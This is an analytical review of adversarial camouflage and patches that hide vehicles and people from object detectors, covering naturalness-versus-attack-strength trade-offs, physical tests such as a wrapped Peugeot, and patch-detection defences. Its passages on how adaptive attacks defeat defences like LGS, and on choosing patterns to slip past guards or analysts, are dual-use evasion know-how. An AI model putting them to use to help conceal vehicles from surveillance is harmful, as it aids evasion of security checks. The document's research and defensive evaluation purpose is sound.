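In October 2026, news reports described a Chinese camouflage, modelled on the octopus, that hides objects from people and AI. Antipov (2026), in *Невидим для человека и для ИИ* ("Invisible to humans and to AI"), traces it to a paper published in *Nature Communications* on 26 October by researchers at Tsinghua and Peking universities. Their system, CephCam, consists of a camera, a computer and OLED screens, rather than a new paint or an artificial skin.

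The camera picks out the main colours of the surroundings. The program then computes a pattern that matches those colours and lowers the chance of detection, and the screens display it. The program can compute a new pattern when the surroundings change, so CephCam can change its attack pattern as well as its colours, unlike Sun and colleagues' simulated colour-changing clothes.

The researchers tested CephCam digitally in six settings, including city, forest, desert and night scenes, with 1,000 pictures for each. According to Antipov, CephCam made cars harder to detect than rival methods did while still matching the background. A pattern optimised against one detector worked less well against unfamiliar ones, so the researchers optimised against several together, which improved results on detectors they had not used.

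The tests with people are the most valuable part. First, 107 volunteers rated how well the cars blended in on a seven-point scale. Another 112 then searched for the cars in pictures of different landscapes. They found fewer of the CephCam cars than of those with the strongest alternatives, and took longer to find them. Few studies of adversarial vehicles have included a search test. Antipov reports that the differences were statistically significant but not their size, so the delay may have been several seconds or a fraction of a second.

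"Invisible" is too strong a claim. The physical prototype is a 1:12 model of a Land Rover with three screens, on the bonnet, doors and roof, and a camera at the top of the windscreen. It relies on an external server with ten graphics cards for the heavier computation. A real vehicle would need far larger screens, bright enough for daylight, and a data link or a powerful computer on board. The camera also can't detect where the observer is standing, so a car parked between a hedge and a white wall would face the same problem as one with ordinary paint. A guard standing next to it would find a car covered in screens more suspicious than one painted army green.

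## How much attack strength naturalness costs

Smoothness penalties, image generators, copied scenery and fixed palettes rule out patterns that might have fooled the detector. Lyu and colleagues, who developed CNCA, conclude that there is "inevitably a trade-off" between naturalness and attack performance. Their reasoning is sound under certain conditions, which experiments often don't meet. In the few published measurements, making a pattern look more natural has reduced the attack's effect by between 0 and about 60%.

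### Why a stricter limit should weaken the attack

The argument has three premises:

1. Tightening the limit only removes patterns. Any pattern that is natural enough for a strict limit is also natural enough for a loose one.
2. The program finds the strongest pattern that each limit allows.
3. Researchers measure strength on the detector, and under the viewing conditions, that the program optimised for.

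Suppose a loose limit allows three patterns, which leave the detector with an AP of 0.10, 0.25 and 0.60, and a strict limit allows only the last two. The program picks the 0.10 pattern under the loose limit and the 0.25 pattern under the strict one. The strict limit can't give a stronger attack, whatever the AP values, because the loose limit allows every pattern that the strict one does.

This gives the direction of the effect but not its size. If the strongest pattern happened to look like ordinary graffiti, a limit that allowed graffiti would not weaken the attack. "Inevitably" is therefore too strong, although the strongest pattern seems unlikely to look like something as plain as silver paint.

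Many methods use a weighted penalty instead of a fixed limit, but a similar result holds. Let A be the attack loss, where lower means a stronger attack, and P the penalty for looking unnatural. Suppose pattern 1 has the lowest possible total at a weight of λ₁, and pattern 2 has the lowest possible total at a higher weight, λ₂. Each pattern beats or ties with the other at its own weight:

A₁ + λ₁P₁ ≤ A₂ + λ₁P₂

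A₂ + λ₂P₂ ≤ A₁ + λ₂P₁

Adding the two lines and cancelling A₁ + A₂ leaves (λ₂ − λ₁)(P₂ − P₁) ≤ 0. Since λ₂ is larger than λ₁, P₂ can't be larger than P₁, so the pattern from the higher weight is at least as natural as the one from the lower weight. The top line then implies A₁ ≤ A₂, so the higher weight's attack is no stronger.

The result is weaker when the loss contains another penalty, Q, as it does in most of these methods. Raising the weight on P then guarantees only that the sum of A and the weighted Q won't fall. A can still fall, making the attack stronger, if the weighted Q rises by at least as much.

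### How the argument can fail

The program changes the colours in small steps, so it can stop at a pattern that beats similar patterns but isn't the best one. According to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a study of defences that only appear to work, allowing larger changes to an image should always raise the attack's success rate, and if it doesn't, the search is probably failing. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends plotting the success rate against the size of the allowed change, and doubling the number of steps to check that the attack doesn't improve.

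The test detector may also differ from the one used to optimize the pattern. Suppose an unrestricted pattern cuts AP to 0.05 on the detector it was optimized against and to 0.50 on an unfamiliar one, while a restricted pattern cuts it to 0.10 and 0.40. The restriction weakened the attack on the first detector but strengthened it on the second, perhaps by ruling out patterns that exploited one network's quirks. An attacker who doesn't know which detector is in use might then prefer the more natural pattern even if it didn't matter whether people noticed it.

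A new method can improve both naturalness and attack strength. NAP searches the pictures that a GAN can make, while *Diffusion to Confusion* (2023) introduced patches made with a diffusion model. The diffusion patches gave the strongest attack on every detector tested, and 69% of votes called them natural, compared with 14% for NAP. Both scores could improve because neither model's pictures are a subset of the other's, so changing models adds new patterns, whereas a stricter naturalness limit only removes them. The trade-off could still exist within each method, because making either kind of patch more natural could weaken its attack.

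### The price of a higher score in UYE

Xie and colleagues report the most detailed measurements for a vehicle. UYE's loss rewards patterns that a trained scorer considers natural, and it can also penalise patterns for moving away from the blending texture, which imitates the surroundings. In one set of tests they turned off the blending-texture penalty and raised only the naturalness weight. The table gives AP@0.5, followed in brackets by the share of the attack's effect that remains:

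| Naturalness weight | GPT-4o score | YOLOv8 | Co-DETR | GroundingDINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.784 | 0.124 (100%) | 0.124 (100%) | 0.040 (100%) |
| 0.1 | 6.317 | 0.280 (64%) | 0.171 (90%) | 0.144 (82%) |
| 0.2 | 6.449 | 0.380 (41%) | 0.246 (74%) | 0.236 (65%) |
| Unpainted car | 5.234 | 0.556 (0%) | 0.596 (0%) | 0.606 (0%) |

The share is each drop in AP as a percentage of the drop at a naturalness weight of 0. On YOLOv8, the pattern with a weight of 0 lowers AP from 0.556 to 0.124, a drop of 0.432. At a weight of 0.1, the drop is 0.276, so the share is 64%.

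The attack weakened on all three detectors, but by very different amounts. A weight of 0.1 removed 36% of the effect on YOLOv8 and only 10% on Co-DETR, so a researcher who tested a single detector could have judged the loss to be large or small depending on which one they chose.

The attack also lost much more strength per point of score as the weight increased. Raising the weight from 0 to 0.1 added 2.5 points to the score and removed 36% of the effect on YOLOv8. Raising it to 0.2 added only 0.13 points and removed another 23%. By then the score was already well above the unpainted car's, so a person probably wouldn't notice any improvement from the extra points.

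GPT-4o's scores are not an independent measure here, because they were used to train the scorer inside the optimisation loop. The volunteers rated the finished UYE pattern but not these test versions. DeepGaze, which predicts where people will look and played no part in the optimisation, shows a much smaller improvement. As the weight rose from 0 to 0.2, its predicted attention to the car fell only from 0.395 to 0.387, compared with 0.244 for an unpainted car. By that measure, the attack lost more than half of its effect on YOLOv8 and became barely less conspicuous.

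A fairer baseline than bare paint is the blending texture without an attack, which left YOLOv8 with an AP of 0.452. Measured from that baseline, the share of attack strength remaining falls to 52% at a weight of 0.1 and 22% at 0.2.

### Settings where both scores improved

Xie and colleagues also varied the blending-texture penalty:

| Blending-texture weight | Naturalness weight | GPT-4o score | DeepGaze attention | YOLOv8 | Co-DETR | GroundingDINO |
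|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0 | 4.629 | 0.365 | 0.317 | 0.385 | 0.141 |
| 0.0001 | 0.1 | 5.855 | 0.360 | 0.218 | 0.277 | 0.120 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 5.566 | 0.326 | 0.406 | 0.469 | 0.224 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 5.573 | 0.284 | 0.439 | 0.539 | 0.323 |
| Blending texture, no attack | – | 5.598 | 0.272 | 0.452 | 0.540 | 0.341 |

With a small blending-texture weight of 0.0001, raising the naturalness weight from 0 to 0.1 improved all five measures. The score rose by 1.2 points, DeepGaze predicted slightly less attention to the car, and the attack became stronger on all three detectors.

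This is consistent with the mathematics because the loss contains two appearance penalties. The naturalness term may have pulled the pattern away from the blending texture, towards designs that suited both the scorer and the attack. The difference could also arise because the search used DINOv2, while the tests used other detectors. Or the search without a naturalness term may have got stuck. Xie and colleagues give one result per setting and don't report the attack loss on DINOv2, so it is hard to tell these explanations apart.

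They conclude more generally that, for a fixed blending-texture weight, suitably increasing the naturalness weight improves both appearance and attack strength. The results support this only when the blending-texture weight is 0.0001. When it was zero, the same increase weakened the attack on every detector.

They also conclude that, for a fixed naturalness weight, a larger blending-texture weight harms both tasks. GPT-4o's scores broadly support this, but DeepGaze's don't. As the blending-texture weight rose from 0.0001 to 0.01, DeepGaze's predicted attention fell from 0.360 to 0.284, close to the blending texture's 0.272. For an attacker who wants to avoid drawing the eye, this is an ordinary trade-off in which a larger weight reduces attention but weakens the attack. The last two rows are nearly identical, as expected, because a heavy enough penalty leaves only the harmless texture.

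The finished UYE pattern weights its two appearance penalties at 0.0001 and 0.1. It keeps 78% of the effect of the version without penalties on YOLOv8, 68% on Co-DETR and 86% on GroundingDINO. In a separate Faster R-CNN test in the same paper, AP is 0.479 for an unpainted car, 0.137 for the finished pattern and 0.044 for what appears to be the version without penalties, so the finished pattern keeps 79% of the effect. A reasonable estimate is that UYE gave up a fifth to a quarter of its effect in simulation for a score two points higher.

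### Adding a naturalness predictor to DAS

Li and colleagues also found a case where both measures improved. They took DAS, the attack that preserves a smiley face, and added a reward for a high score from DPA, their predictor of human naturalness ratings. They made three patterns with the DPA reward at different weights and four without it, including the original DAS. Eleven new participants rated ten pictures of each pattern.

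Compared with the original DAS, adding DPA raised naturalness by 18.93% and attack capability by 2.70%. Compared with the most natural version of plain DAS, it raised naturalness by 8.65% and attack capability by 11.21%.

This test has an important advantage over the UYE table because people judged the result, whereas the table uses scores from the same model that supplied the training scores. It makes sense that DAS left room to improve, because it measures naturalness by how closely a pattern preserves the smiley, which can rule out harmless changes and allow ugly ones. A better measure can make the pattern less ugly while keeping the parts that fool the network.

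The evidence for a stronger attack is weak, however. The 2.70% gain is only about one and a half percentage points on the researchers' scale. They report no statistical test of the trade-off, explaining that a proper one would require tuning the attacks to exactly equal strength, which would take too much computation. DAS targeted image classifiers here, so the gain might not apply to detectors.

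The naturalness result is firmer but also flawed. The lowest DPA weight had no significant effect. Li and colleagues give the same 18.93% improvement for the two higher weights, although the test statistics are very different, so one figure may be a copying error. For the highest weight, their reported F of 3.82 falls just short of significance at the 5% level, although they call it significant. All ratings fell roughly between 1.9 and 2.6 out of 5, so even the improved patterns were rated low.

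In the wider PAN data, a more natural attack can also be a stronger one. Of the five attacks, MeshAdv got the highest naturalness rating and was the second strongest, cutting the classifier's accuracy from 77% to 38%. CAMOU got the lowest rating and cut accuracy only to 42%. Li and colleagues report that attack capability and naturalness are inversely related in general. This trend is clear when unpainted cars are included, since they look most natural and fool the classifier least, but it can be misleading when comparing individual attacks.

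### CNCA's thresholds

Lyu and colleagues tried five limits on the adversarial feature that CNCA adds to a text prompt, in this case "yellow black graffiti":

| Limit | AP@0.5 on YOLOv3 | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.606 | 4.79 |
| 0.5 | 0.449 | 3.54 |
| 1 | 0.479 | 3.33 |
| 1.5 | 0.481 | 1.46 |
| None | 0.520 | 1.71 |

Loosening the limit from 0.1 to 0.5 made the texture look less natural and the attack stronger. Each further loosening, to 1, 1.5 and then no limit, weakened the attack, though even with no limit it was stronger than at 0.1. The texture made with a limit of 0.5 looked more natural and attacked more strongly than any made with a looser limit. The paper describes a steady trade-off between naturalness and attack strength, but only the change from 0.1 to 0.5 fits that description.

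The argument for a trade-off should apply especially well here, because every feature allowed at 0.5 is also allowed at 1, and YOLOv3 was the detector used for both optimisation and testing. With no limit, the optimisation could have produced the texture that scored 0.449, but it ended with one that scored 0.520. The most likely explanation is an imperfect search. The gradient has to pass through 20 steps of image generation, and large adversarial features may push the diffusion model into a region where small corrections no longer help. Running the optimisation for longer, or from several starting points, would test this.

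The table shows a large loss of attack strength at the natural end. Measured as the drop from the unpainted car's score of 0.712, the texture with a limit of 0.1 has only 40% of the effect of the one with a limit of 0.5. It isn't much better than the random camouflage in Lyu and colleagues' main comparison, which scored 0.642. The real loss may be larger, because the search at looser limits seems to have missed stronger patterns.

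The naturalness scores are probably average ranks. They are labelled as scores in the table but described as average ranks in the text, and they add up to 14.83, close to the 15 expected if everyone had ranked the five textures from 1 to 5. A score of 4.79 would then mean that nearly everyone put that texture first among the five. It wouldn't mean that the texture looked better than the unpainted car that got 4.68 in the main survey. The survey also asked how well the textures matched the prompt, which is a different question from whether they look natural.

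Lyu and colleagues seem to have used a limit of 1 for this prompt when they compared styles, since the AP is the same (0.479). Judging from the table, a limit of 0.5 would probably have made the texture both stronger and more natural-looking.

### A smoother curve from MVPatch

The clearest gradual trade-off comes from *MVPatch*, which makes patches for people to wear. Its loss includes a weight on resemblance to a chosen picture, and the researchers tested nine values of that weight from 1 to 3. They also made a patch with no resemblance term for a separate comparison. The table shows a selection, with AP averaged over eight detectors, five of which were in the loop:

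| Resemblance weight | Naturalness score | Mean AP | Effect remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 25.4% | 100% |
| 1 | 36 | 32.3% | 83% |
| 1.5 | 57 | 34.4% | 78% |
| 2 | 68 | 34.0% | 79% |
| 2.5 | 76 | 36.6% | 72% |
| 3 | 81 | 39.7% | 64% |
| The picture itself, no attack | 100 | 65.7% | 0% |

The last column shows the effect relative to the unaltered picture, so it excludes the effect of covering someone's chest with any picture. This baseline is fairer than the unpainted car in the UYE table.

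The curve has small reversals. For example, a weight of 2 gives a slightly stronger attack than 1.5, even though the patch is closer to the picture. Overall, attack strength clearly falls as the weight rises, but the loss is moderate for most of the range. The researchers recommend a weight of 2.5, which keeps 72% of the effect.

The naturalness score combines two measures of how close the patch's pixels are to the picture's, with random and plain grey patches at 0. It doesn't use ratings from people, and the researchers don't report how people rated each setting. The curve therefore shows how much attack strength a patch loses by resembling a picture, which may differ from how much it loses by escaping people's notice.

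The main comparison with other methods may not use the recommended patch either. The researchers say they used a weight of 2.5, but the patch's AP values average 32.19%, which matches the result for a weight of 1.25, where the naturalness score is only 42. If they did use 1.25, the comparison overstates the method's attack strength at the recommended level of naturalness.

### Why results from different papers don't form a curve

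A trend line fitted to AP and naturalness ratings, with one point per paper, would mostly reflect differences between the experiments.

The area covered by the pattern can matter more than its design. In Lyu and colleagues' tests, DAS covered only part of the car and lowered Faster R-CNN's AP by 7%, from 0.771 to 0.719. Xie and colleagues extended every method to all visible surfaces, and DAS then lowered the AP of the same type of detector by 75%, from 0.479 to 0.120. The simulations also differ in other ways, but coverage probably explains much of the gap.

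A method may also be tested on a task it wasn't made for. Xie and colleagues put ready-made NAP patterns on cars, although NAP patches were originally designed to hide people. NAP's weak results on cars are therefore poor evidence that looking natural made it less effective.

*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* also makes an uneven comparison. On aerial photographs, Faster R-CNN's AP was 89% under NAP and 23% under the paper's own method. NAP used the same small patch in every photograph, while the paper's method repainted the whole vehicle separately in each one.

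Ratings vary just as much between studies. NAP patches got more than 60% of the possible votes in their developers' survey but 14% in *Diffusion to Confusion*. The two surveys compared NAP with different patches, and participants in the later one saw examples of what the researchers meant by a naturalistic patch. The questions also differ between vehicle studies, so a muddy brown van might score well for matching its surroundings but poorly for being "natural and beautiful".

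The image-editing researchers recognise part of this problem. They limited their naturalness survey to variants of their own method because, they say, rival methods also differ in how well they preserve the vehicle's shape and how strongly they attack, and both can affect how realistic the result looks.

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) finds similar inconsistencies in tests of attacks on image files. Researchers use different models, datasets, definitions of success, implementations and computing budgets. An attack that ran for longer can look stronger even if its patterns have no inherent advantage.

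*VFACamou* doesn't show how much its naturalness penalties weaken the attack, because it reports a colour similarity but no attack success rate for the version without them. The version with the penalties succeeded 93% of the time on Faster R-CNN, so they can't have lowered the success rate there by more than 7 percentage points. But the same clothes succeeded only 40% of the time on YOLOv3, where the penalties could have lowered it by far more.

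### What a proper trade-off curve would report

A trade-off curve shows the strongest attack a method can achieve at each level of naturalness. A single point on each curve isn't enough to compare two methods, because the curves may cross. One method might be stronger than the other when any graffiti is acceptable but weaker when the car has to look like a courier's van.

In the neighbouring field of image classification, the ranking of defended models often depends on how much an attacker may change the image. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) compared defended classifiers under different limits on the size of that change. On one standard set of images, 17 defences moved at least five places in the ranking as the limit varied. On another set, all ten models moved at least two places.

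Any single attack gives only an estimate of the true curve, since a better search might find a stronger attack. Scionis and colleagues therefore run a large pool of attacks and keep the best result for each image. Camouflage researchers could also pool their methods, but a car has the same paint in every photograph, so they would have to average each pattern's strength over all the views and choose the single best pattern.

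By the same reasoning, a UYE setting is worth keeping only if no other setting is at least as good on both measures and better on one. Four of the seven settings meet this standard when judged by GPT-4o's scores and YOLOv8's AP, and four do when judged by DeepGaze and YOLOv8. Only the version with no appearance penalties and the finished UYE pattern meet it both times. That supports Xie and colleagues' choice of weights better than either measure does alone.

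For painted vehicles, a useful experiment would start with no naturalness limit and tighten it gradually until only a harmless pattern was left. At each limit, the researchers would run the search several times from different starting points and check that more iterations no longer helped. They would publish all the results, including any where a stricter limit gave a stronger attack, because readers could use those to judge how reliable the search is.

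In a fair comparison, every pattern would cover the same parts of the same car and appear in the same views. Researchers would report AP for the detector used to optimize the patterns and for several others of different designs. They would also test an unpainted car and one with a harmless pattern in the same style, such as ordinary graffiti for a graffiti attack.

People who had no part in training any scorer would then judge all the cars, including the harmless ones, in one session by answering one clearly stated question. The vertical axis can be a rating if the aim is to measure naturalness, but it should be the share of people who would stop the car if the aim is to get past a guard. The curve should also show the uncertainty in both measurements, because with eleven raters, or one run per setting, a difference of a few percent could easily be due to chance.

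Summarising the curve by its area would make the result depend on how the naturalness scale was drawn, because the step from 2 to 3 may not represent the same change in naturalness as the step from 4 to 5. Scionis and colleagues can use the area between curves because their horizontal axis is a measured distance. Reporting the AP at a few meaningful levels, such as "as natural as a car with ordinary graffiti" and "as natural as an unpainted car", would be more informative than a single number.

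## Tests on real surfaces and against automatic defences

Nearly all the scores that show the trade-off come from simulated pictures or edited image files. In real conditions, the ink may print slightly the wrong colour, the sun may glare off a door, and the camera may be out of focus. Researchers have tested the natural-looking vehicle patterns physically only on a small scale, mostly on toys.

### Model cars, a toy truck and a projector

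Lyu and colleagues printed CNCA and fixed it to a 1:12 model of an Audi E-Tron. They took 96 photographs of it from different heights, directions and distances, and did the same for a plain model. AP@0.5 fell on all five detectors they tried:

| Detector | Plain model | CNCA |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 (used in the optimisation) | 0.705 | 0.363 |
| YOLOX | 0.619 | 0.244 |
| SSD | 0.704 | 0.237 |
| CenterNet | 0.846 | 0.628 |
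| RetinaNet | 0.917 | 0.692 |

On real surfaces, YOLOv3's average precision fell by about half, compared with a third in simulation, perhaps because the simulated pictures included fog. The average precision of CenterNet and RetinaNet fell by only about a quarter.

Lyu and colleagues say they printed five kinds of camouflage for the physical test, but their table gives scores only for CNCA, so there is no harmless pattern to compare it with. In simulation, random camouflage had about a third of CNCA's effect, so some of the drop on the model car probably also came from its unusual paint.

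UYE did much worse. Xie and colleagues printed it and several rivals on paper, stuck them to a toy truck on asphalt, and photographed the truck with a phone from several viewpoints. The first two columns of scores are AP:

| Pattern | YOLOv8 | GroundingDINO | GPT-4o naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain truck | 0.739 | 0.922 | 4.9 |
| Blending texture only | 0.898 | 0.864 | 4.8 |
| DAS | 0.715 | 0.619 | 3.8 |
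| FCA | 0.775 | 0.731 | 4.0 |
| TPA | 0.741 | 0.877 | 5.2 |
| DAC | 0.776 | 0.844 | 5.6 |
| UYE | 0.838 | 0.802 | 6.1 |

YOLOv8 detected the toy truck more easily with UYE on it than without, although UYE had cut the same detector's AP by more than half in simulation. Five of the six patterns raised YOLOv8's score, so the effect may have come from covering this toy in printed paper rather than from a flaw in UYE.

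UYE weakened GroundingDINO, but the blending texture alone produced about half of that effect. DAS and FCA, the two patterns with the lowest naturalness scores, weakened it far more, although UYE had beaten both on this detector in simulation. UYE may have lost this lead in the physical test because it depends on subtler colour differences, which paper and a phone camera reproduce less faithfully.

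Xie and colleagues still rank UYE first overall, with a combined score of 0.68. Half of that score comes from GPT-4o's naturalness ratings, so UYE could come first even though it improved YOLOv8's detection.

For *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*, Fang and colleagues projected their designs onto 3D-printed model vehicles, 18 centimetres long, instead of printing the designs. They lit each model with a projector in a nearly dark room and photographed it with a phone beside the projector. Their program generated a camouflage from that photograph. They then projected the camouflage onto the model and photographed it again.

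Faster R-CNN failed on all 15 test images, an attack success rate of 100%. But the researchers counted a detection only if its confidence exceeded 0.948 for the aerial scenes or 0.806 for the everyday ones. They chose these thresholds for the best balance of precision and recall on ordinary pictures. Some of the camouflaged vehicles apparently still had boxes with a confidence of 0.5 to 0.7, which would have counted as detections at a more typical threshold. Each design also had to work from only one camera position and against only the detector it was made for. The test shows that the designs can still work when projected and photographed with a phone, but those conditions are very different from paint on a car in daylight.

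None of these small tests shows that people fail to notice a real vehicle. The surveys by Lyu and colleagues and by Fang and colleagues used only simulated or edited pictures, and GPT-4o scored the toy truck.

### A full-size Peugeot

In *Does Adversarial Camouflage Really Work on Real Objects?*, Di, Cai and colleagues (2026) wrapped a Peugeot 307 saloon in matte film printed with an adversarial pattern. They describe this as the first quantitative test of full-coverage camouflage on a real vehicle.

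The pattern came from earlier work, which had optimised it against YOLOv3 for a different car. To fit it to the Peugeot, the researchers matched up the bonnet, doors, roof and boot, resized each part separately and blended the joins. The earlier work had printed the pattern at 1:24 scale, so the researchers used an AI upscaler to add detail for full-size printing.

The researchers photographed the car parked facing north, south, east and west. They walked around it at two distances and also took pictures from a roof about two storeys up. The 394 photographs include the car before and after wrapping, about a week apart.

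| Detector | AP@0.5, plain | AP@0.5, wrapped | Missed, plain | Missed, wrapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 98.8% | 94.1% | 3.9% | 17.0% |
| YOLOv8 | 98.7% | 95.9% | 4.7% | 10.5% |
| YOLO11 | 99.0% | 97.2% | 4.4% | 7.4% |
| SSD | 99.5% | 98.5% | 14.1% | 12.7% |
| Faster R-CNN | 97.4% | 92.0% | 13.6% | 10.4% |
| RT-DETR | 99.5% | 98.4% | 0% | 2.5% |

The wrap had a real but small effect on YOLOv5, the oldest YOLO model in the test, and a smaller one on its successors. SSD and Faster R-CNN missed the wrapped car slightly less often than the plain one. Di and colleagues attribute this partly to the week between the two sets of photographs. If a change in weather or camera position can shift the miss rate by three percentage points, the increases for YOLO11 and RT-DETR may not be due to the wrap either.

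The researchers also compared the wrap with a simulation and a scale model. This table shows how many percentage points AP fell by, using the stricter average over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95:

| Detector | Simulation | Scale model | Real car |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 36 | 17 | 2 |
| YOLOv8 | 35 | 25 | −1 |
| RT-DETR | 46 | 23 | −2 |

On the real car the effect almost disappeared, and two of the detectors did slightly better with the wrap than without it. Success on a model car is therefore weak evidence that a pattern will work at full size.

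Di and colleagues suggest several causes:

- Stretching, cropping and joining the pattern for a different car damaged it, and so did enlarging it.
- Daylight, the film's reflectance and the printer changed the colours that reached the camera.
- The detectors had learned from a large and varied collection of photographs, so they may rely more on a car's shape than on its surface.
- The windows, wheels and headlights remained visible.

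They didn't test these causes separately. The plain car was also easier to detect in the real photographs. YOLOv5 missed it in only 4% of them, compared with 29% of the simulated pictures, which suggests that it only barely detected the car in some of the other simulated pictures.

An attacker could probably do better with a pattern made for the target car and detector. Huang and colleagues' UPC, for example, stopped Faster R-CNN from recognising two real cars in most photographs, although they tested a narrower range of angles. The Peugeot test better represents an attacker who downloads a published pattern and has it printed.

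### Printing, light and distance

Conditions that weaken an attack can make the pattern look either better or worse to people. Distance blurs the fine detail that an attack may need, but it also hides odd details from people. The PAN raters found simulated cars more natural from farther away. It is therefore easier to make a pattern look ordinary to an analyst with an aerial photograph than to a guard at a gate, but the attack on the analyst's software may be weaker.

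Poor light may make camouflage look less ordinary to people and work less well against detectors. The PAN raters gave lower scores in poor light, and Lou and colleagues found that low light weakened several patterns on a model car. Di and colleagues took 200 more photographs of the Peugeot between late afternoon and dusk. YOLOv5 missed the wrapped car in 7.6% of them, compared with 17% by day, and SSD never missed it. The researchers conclude that dim light hides the pattern's detail. But they give no evening figures for the plain car, which SSD had missed in 14% of the daytime photographs, so the evening photographs may simply have been easier for the detectors.

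Poor conditions can also harm the detector itself. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) found that adversarial patches combined with natural image noise did more damage than patches alone.

Printing is also likely to affect evasion and inconspicuousness differently. Printers can't reproduce the most vivid colours on a screen, so printing may weaken an attack that depends on them while making the car less garish. A small mismatch where the film crosses a door gap would hardly affect what a camera records from 30 metres away, but someone standing beside the car could see that the graffiti didn't line up. Di and colleagues checked the design for unprintable colours but report no test of how the finished car looked to people.

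They also took 26 pictures of the wrapped car from a drone. Different detectors labelled it "snowboard", "cell phone" and "bottle", which the researchers treat as a sign that detectors have a fundamental weakness when viewing objects from above. They report no drone pictures of the plain car. Liang and colleagues' simulation suggests that such detectors perform poorly on any car seen from a steep angle, so the wrap may be only partly responsible for the errors.

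### How software looks for a patch

A pattern that looks ordinary to people may still trigger an automatic defence. Most of these defences locate patches, usually small squares on pedestrians, and mask them before the image reaches the detector.

A simple check, Local Gradients Smoothing (LGS), looks for areas where neighbouring pixels differ sharply. Another, Jedi, looks for high local entropy, which measures how varied the pixels in a small window are:

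H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the share of pixels with a particular shade. A window with only one shade has an entropy of 0. Two equally common shades give 1, and 16 equally common shades give 4. A patch of multicoloured noise has many shades in every window, so it stands out against a plain coat. A cartoon or a picture of a dog has larger areas of similar colour and may score no higher than the surroundings. Lowering the alarm threshold would catch more of these patches but also more gravel and leaves.

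Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, compared 11 defences against 94 patches. They also tried adaptive attacks, which optimise a patch to defeat both the defence and the detector. Adding a smoothness penalty defeated LGS fairly easily. This helps attackers, because smoothness barely weakened FCA and ACTIVE. Jedi held up better because lowering a patch's entropy also weakened the attack.

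### Natural-looking patches

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *NAPGuard*, designed a defence specifically for natural-looking patches. It is an object detector with a single class, "patch". During training, it sees each picture x both in its original form and sharpened:

G(x) = x − ∇²x

The Laplacian, ∇²x, compares each pixel with its neighbours, so subtracting it exaggerates fine detail everywhere. The patch is then no longer the only busy part of the picture. An extra loss term penalises the network if its features for the two versions differ:

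L_p = average of ‖F(x) − F(G(x))‖²

where F(x) is the list of features. This is meant to teach the network what distinguishes a patch from other fine detail. When the finished system checks a new picture, it first blurs areas that are rich in natural features, so that any adversarial detail stands out more.

Wu and colleagues trained and tested NAPGuard, which locates adversarial patches, on 9,266 pictures containing 25 different patches, 15 of them natural-looking. Its average precision (AP) on natural-looking patches was, on average, 60 percentage points higher than that of earlier methods. One of those methods, LGS, had an AP of 4% to 6% on natural-looking patches, but it also scored 3% to 13% on conspicuous ones, so the patches' natural look wasn't the main reason for its low scores.

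Defences locate a patch so that the detector can find the person again, so Zheng and colleagues measured how well it did this after each defence had covered the suspected patch. The scores are AP@0.5 for people, as percentages. SAC and PAD try to outline the patch, while NutNet, which is trained on ordinary pictures, covers areas that it can't reconstruct.

| Patch | No defence | SAC | NAPGuard | NutNet | PAD |
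|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-SEA (conspicuous) | 37 | 49 | 79 | 68 | 74 |
| AdvPatch (conspicuous) | 34 | 52 | 74 | 72 | 68 |
| NAP (dog, from a GAN) | 73 | 73 | 81 | 81 | 83 |
| *Diffusion to Confusion* (dog) | 71 | 71 | 74 | 81 | 85 |

The natural patches evaded the defences more often. Detectors in this benchmark score about 93% on pictures without patches. NAPGuard recovered roughly three-quarters of the drop from that score caused by T-SEA, but only 40% of the drop caused by NAP and 13% of the drop caused by the diffusion patch.

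But the natural patches had done much less damage before the defences were applied. With SAC running, the detector still found far fewer people wearing T-SEA than wearing either dog patch. Even with NAPGuard, the diffusion patch was only about as effective as AdvPatch. An attacker who cares only about the final detection rate gains little from a natural look here, and loses a lot if the defence is weak or absent.

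Natural patches are harder to catch, which Wu and colleagues attribute to fine detail that resembles the surroundings. Zheng and colleagues measured the fine detail and found little difference between natural and conspicuous patches. They think natural patches are harder to catch because they are unfamiliar, since conspicuous patches resemble each other statistically and natural ones don't resemble them. A version of AdvTexture supports this view. Although conspicuous, it was statistically unlike the other patches, and it also got past NAPGuard.

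Other researchers' tests of NAPGuard gave mixed results. *DynamicPAE* (2024) reports that its AP was 0.66 for patches from NAP and 0.71 for patches from T-SEA, a small difference given how different the patches look. Its AP was 0.95 on the strongest version of the paper's own attack, and weaker versions were harder to detect. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), NAPGuard scored 99% on the pedestrian photographs it had trained on but 43% to 58% on four other image sets, where it often missed small patches.

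Jing and colleagues (2024) designed PAD to work without examples of attacks, and it resisted Zheng and colleagues' adaptive attacks well. But it needs about 30 seconds per picture, which is far too slow for a moving car. It also mistook people for patches when Zheng and colleagues tested it on printed patches.

That physical test used 30 patches and 540 frames of video. Without a defence, the patches became less effective with distance, with AP rising from about 60% close to the camera to 85% at nine metres. Brighter light also weakened them. LGS and NAPGuard both worked well on the printed patches, but defences did worst when the patch roughly faced the camera, which is the angle that matters most to an attacker.

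### Retraining and its cost

If defences fail because the patches are unfamiliar, training on more varied examples should help. Zheng and colleagues retrained three defences on their own collection of patches, which raised AP by 15 points on average. The table shows two of these defences, and its last two patches were not in the retraining set.

| Patch | SAC, before | SAC, after | NAPGuard, before | NAPGuard, after |
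|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-SEA | 52 | 72 | 84 | 86 |
| NAP | 70 | 77 | 79 | 85 |
| *Diffusion to Confusion* | 69 | 76 | 71 | 86 |
| AdvCloak | 4 | 71 | 52 | 73 |
| AdvTshirt | 34 | 64 | 50 | 71 |

After retraining, NAPGuard handled the natural patches almost exactly as well as it handled T-SEA, so looking natural was no longer an advantage, at least for kinds of patch that the defence had already seen. Retraining doesn't always help against new kinds. The third defence, Ad-YOLO, improved only from 18% to 22% on AdvCloak.

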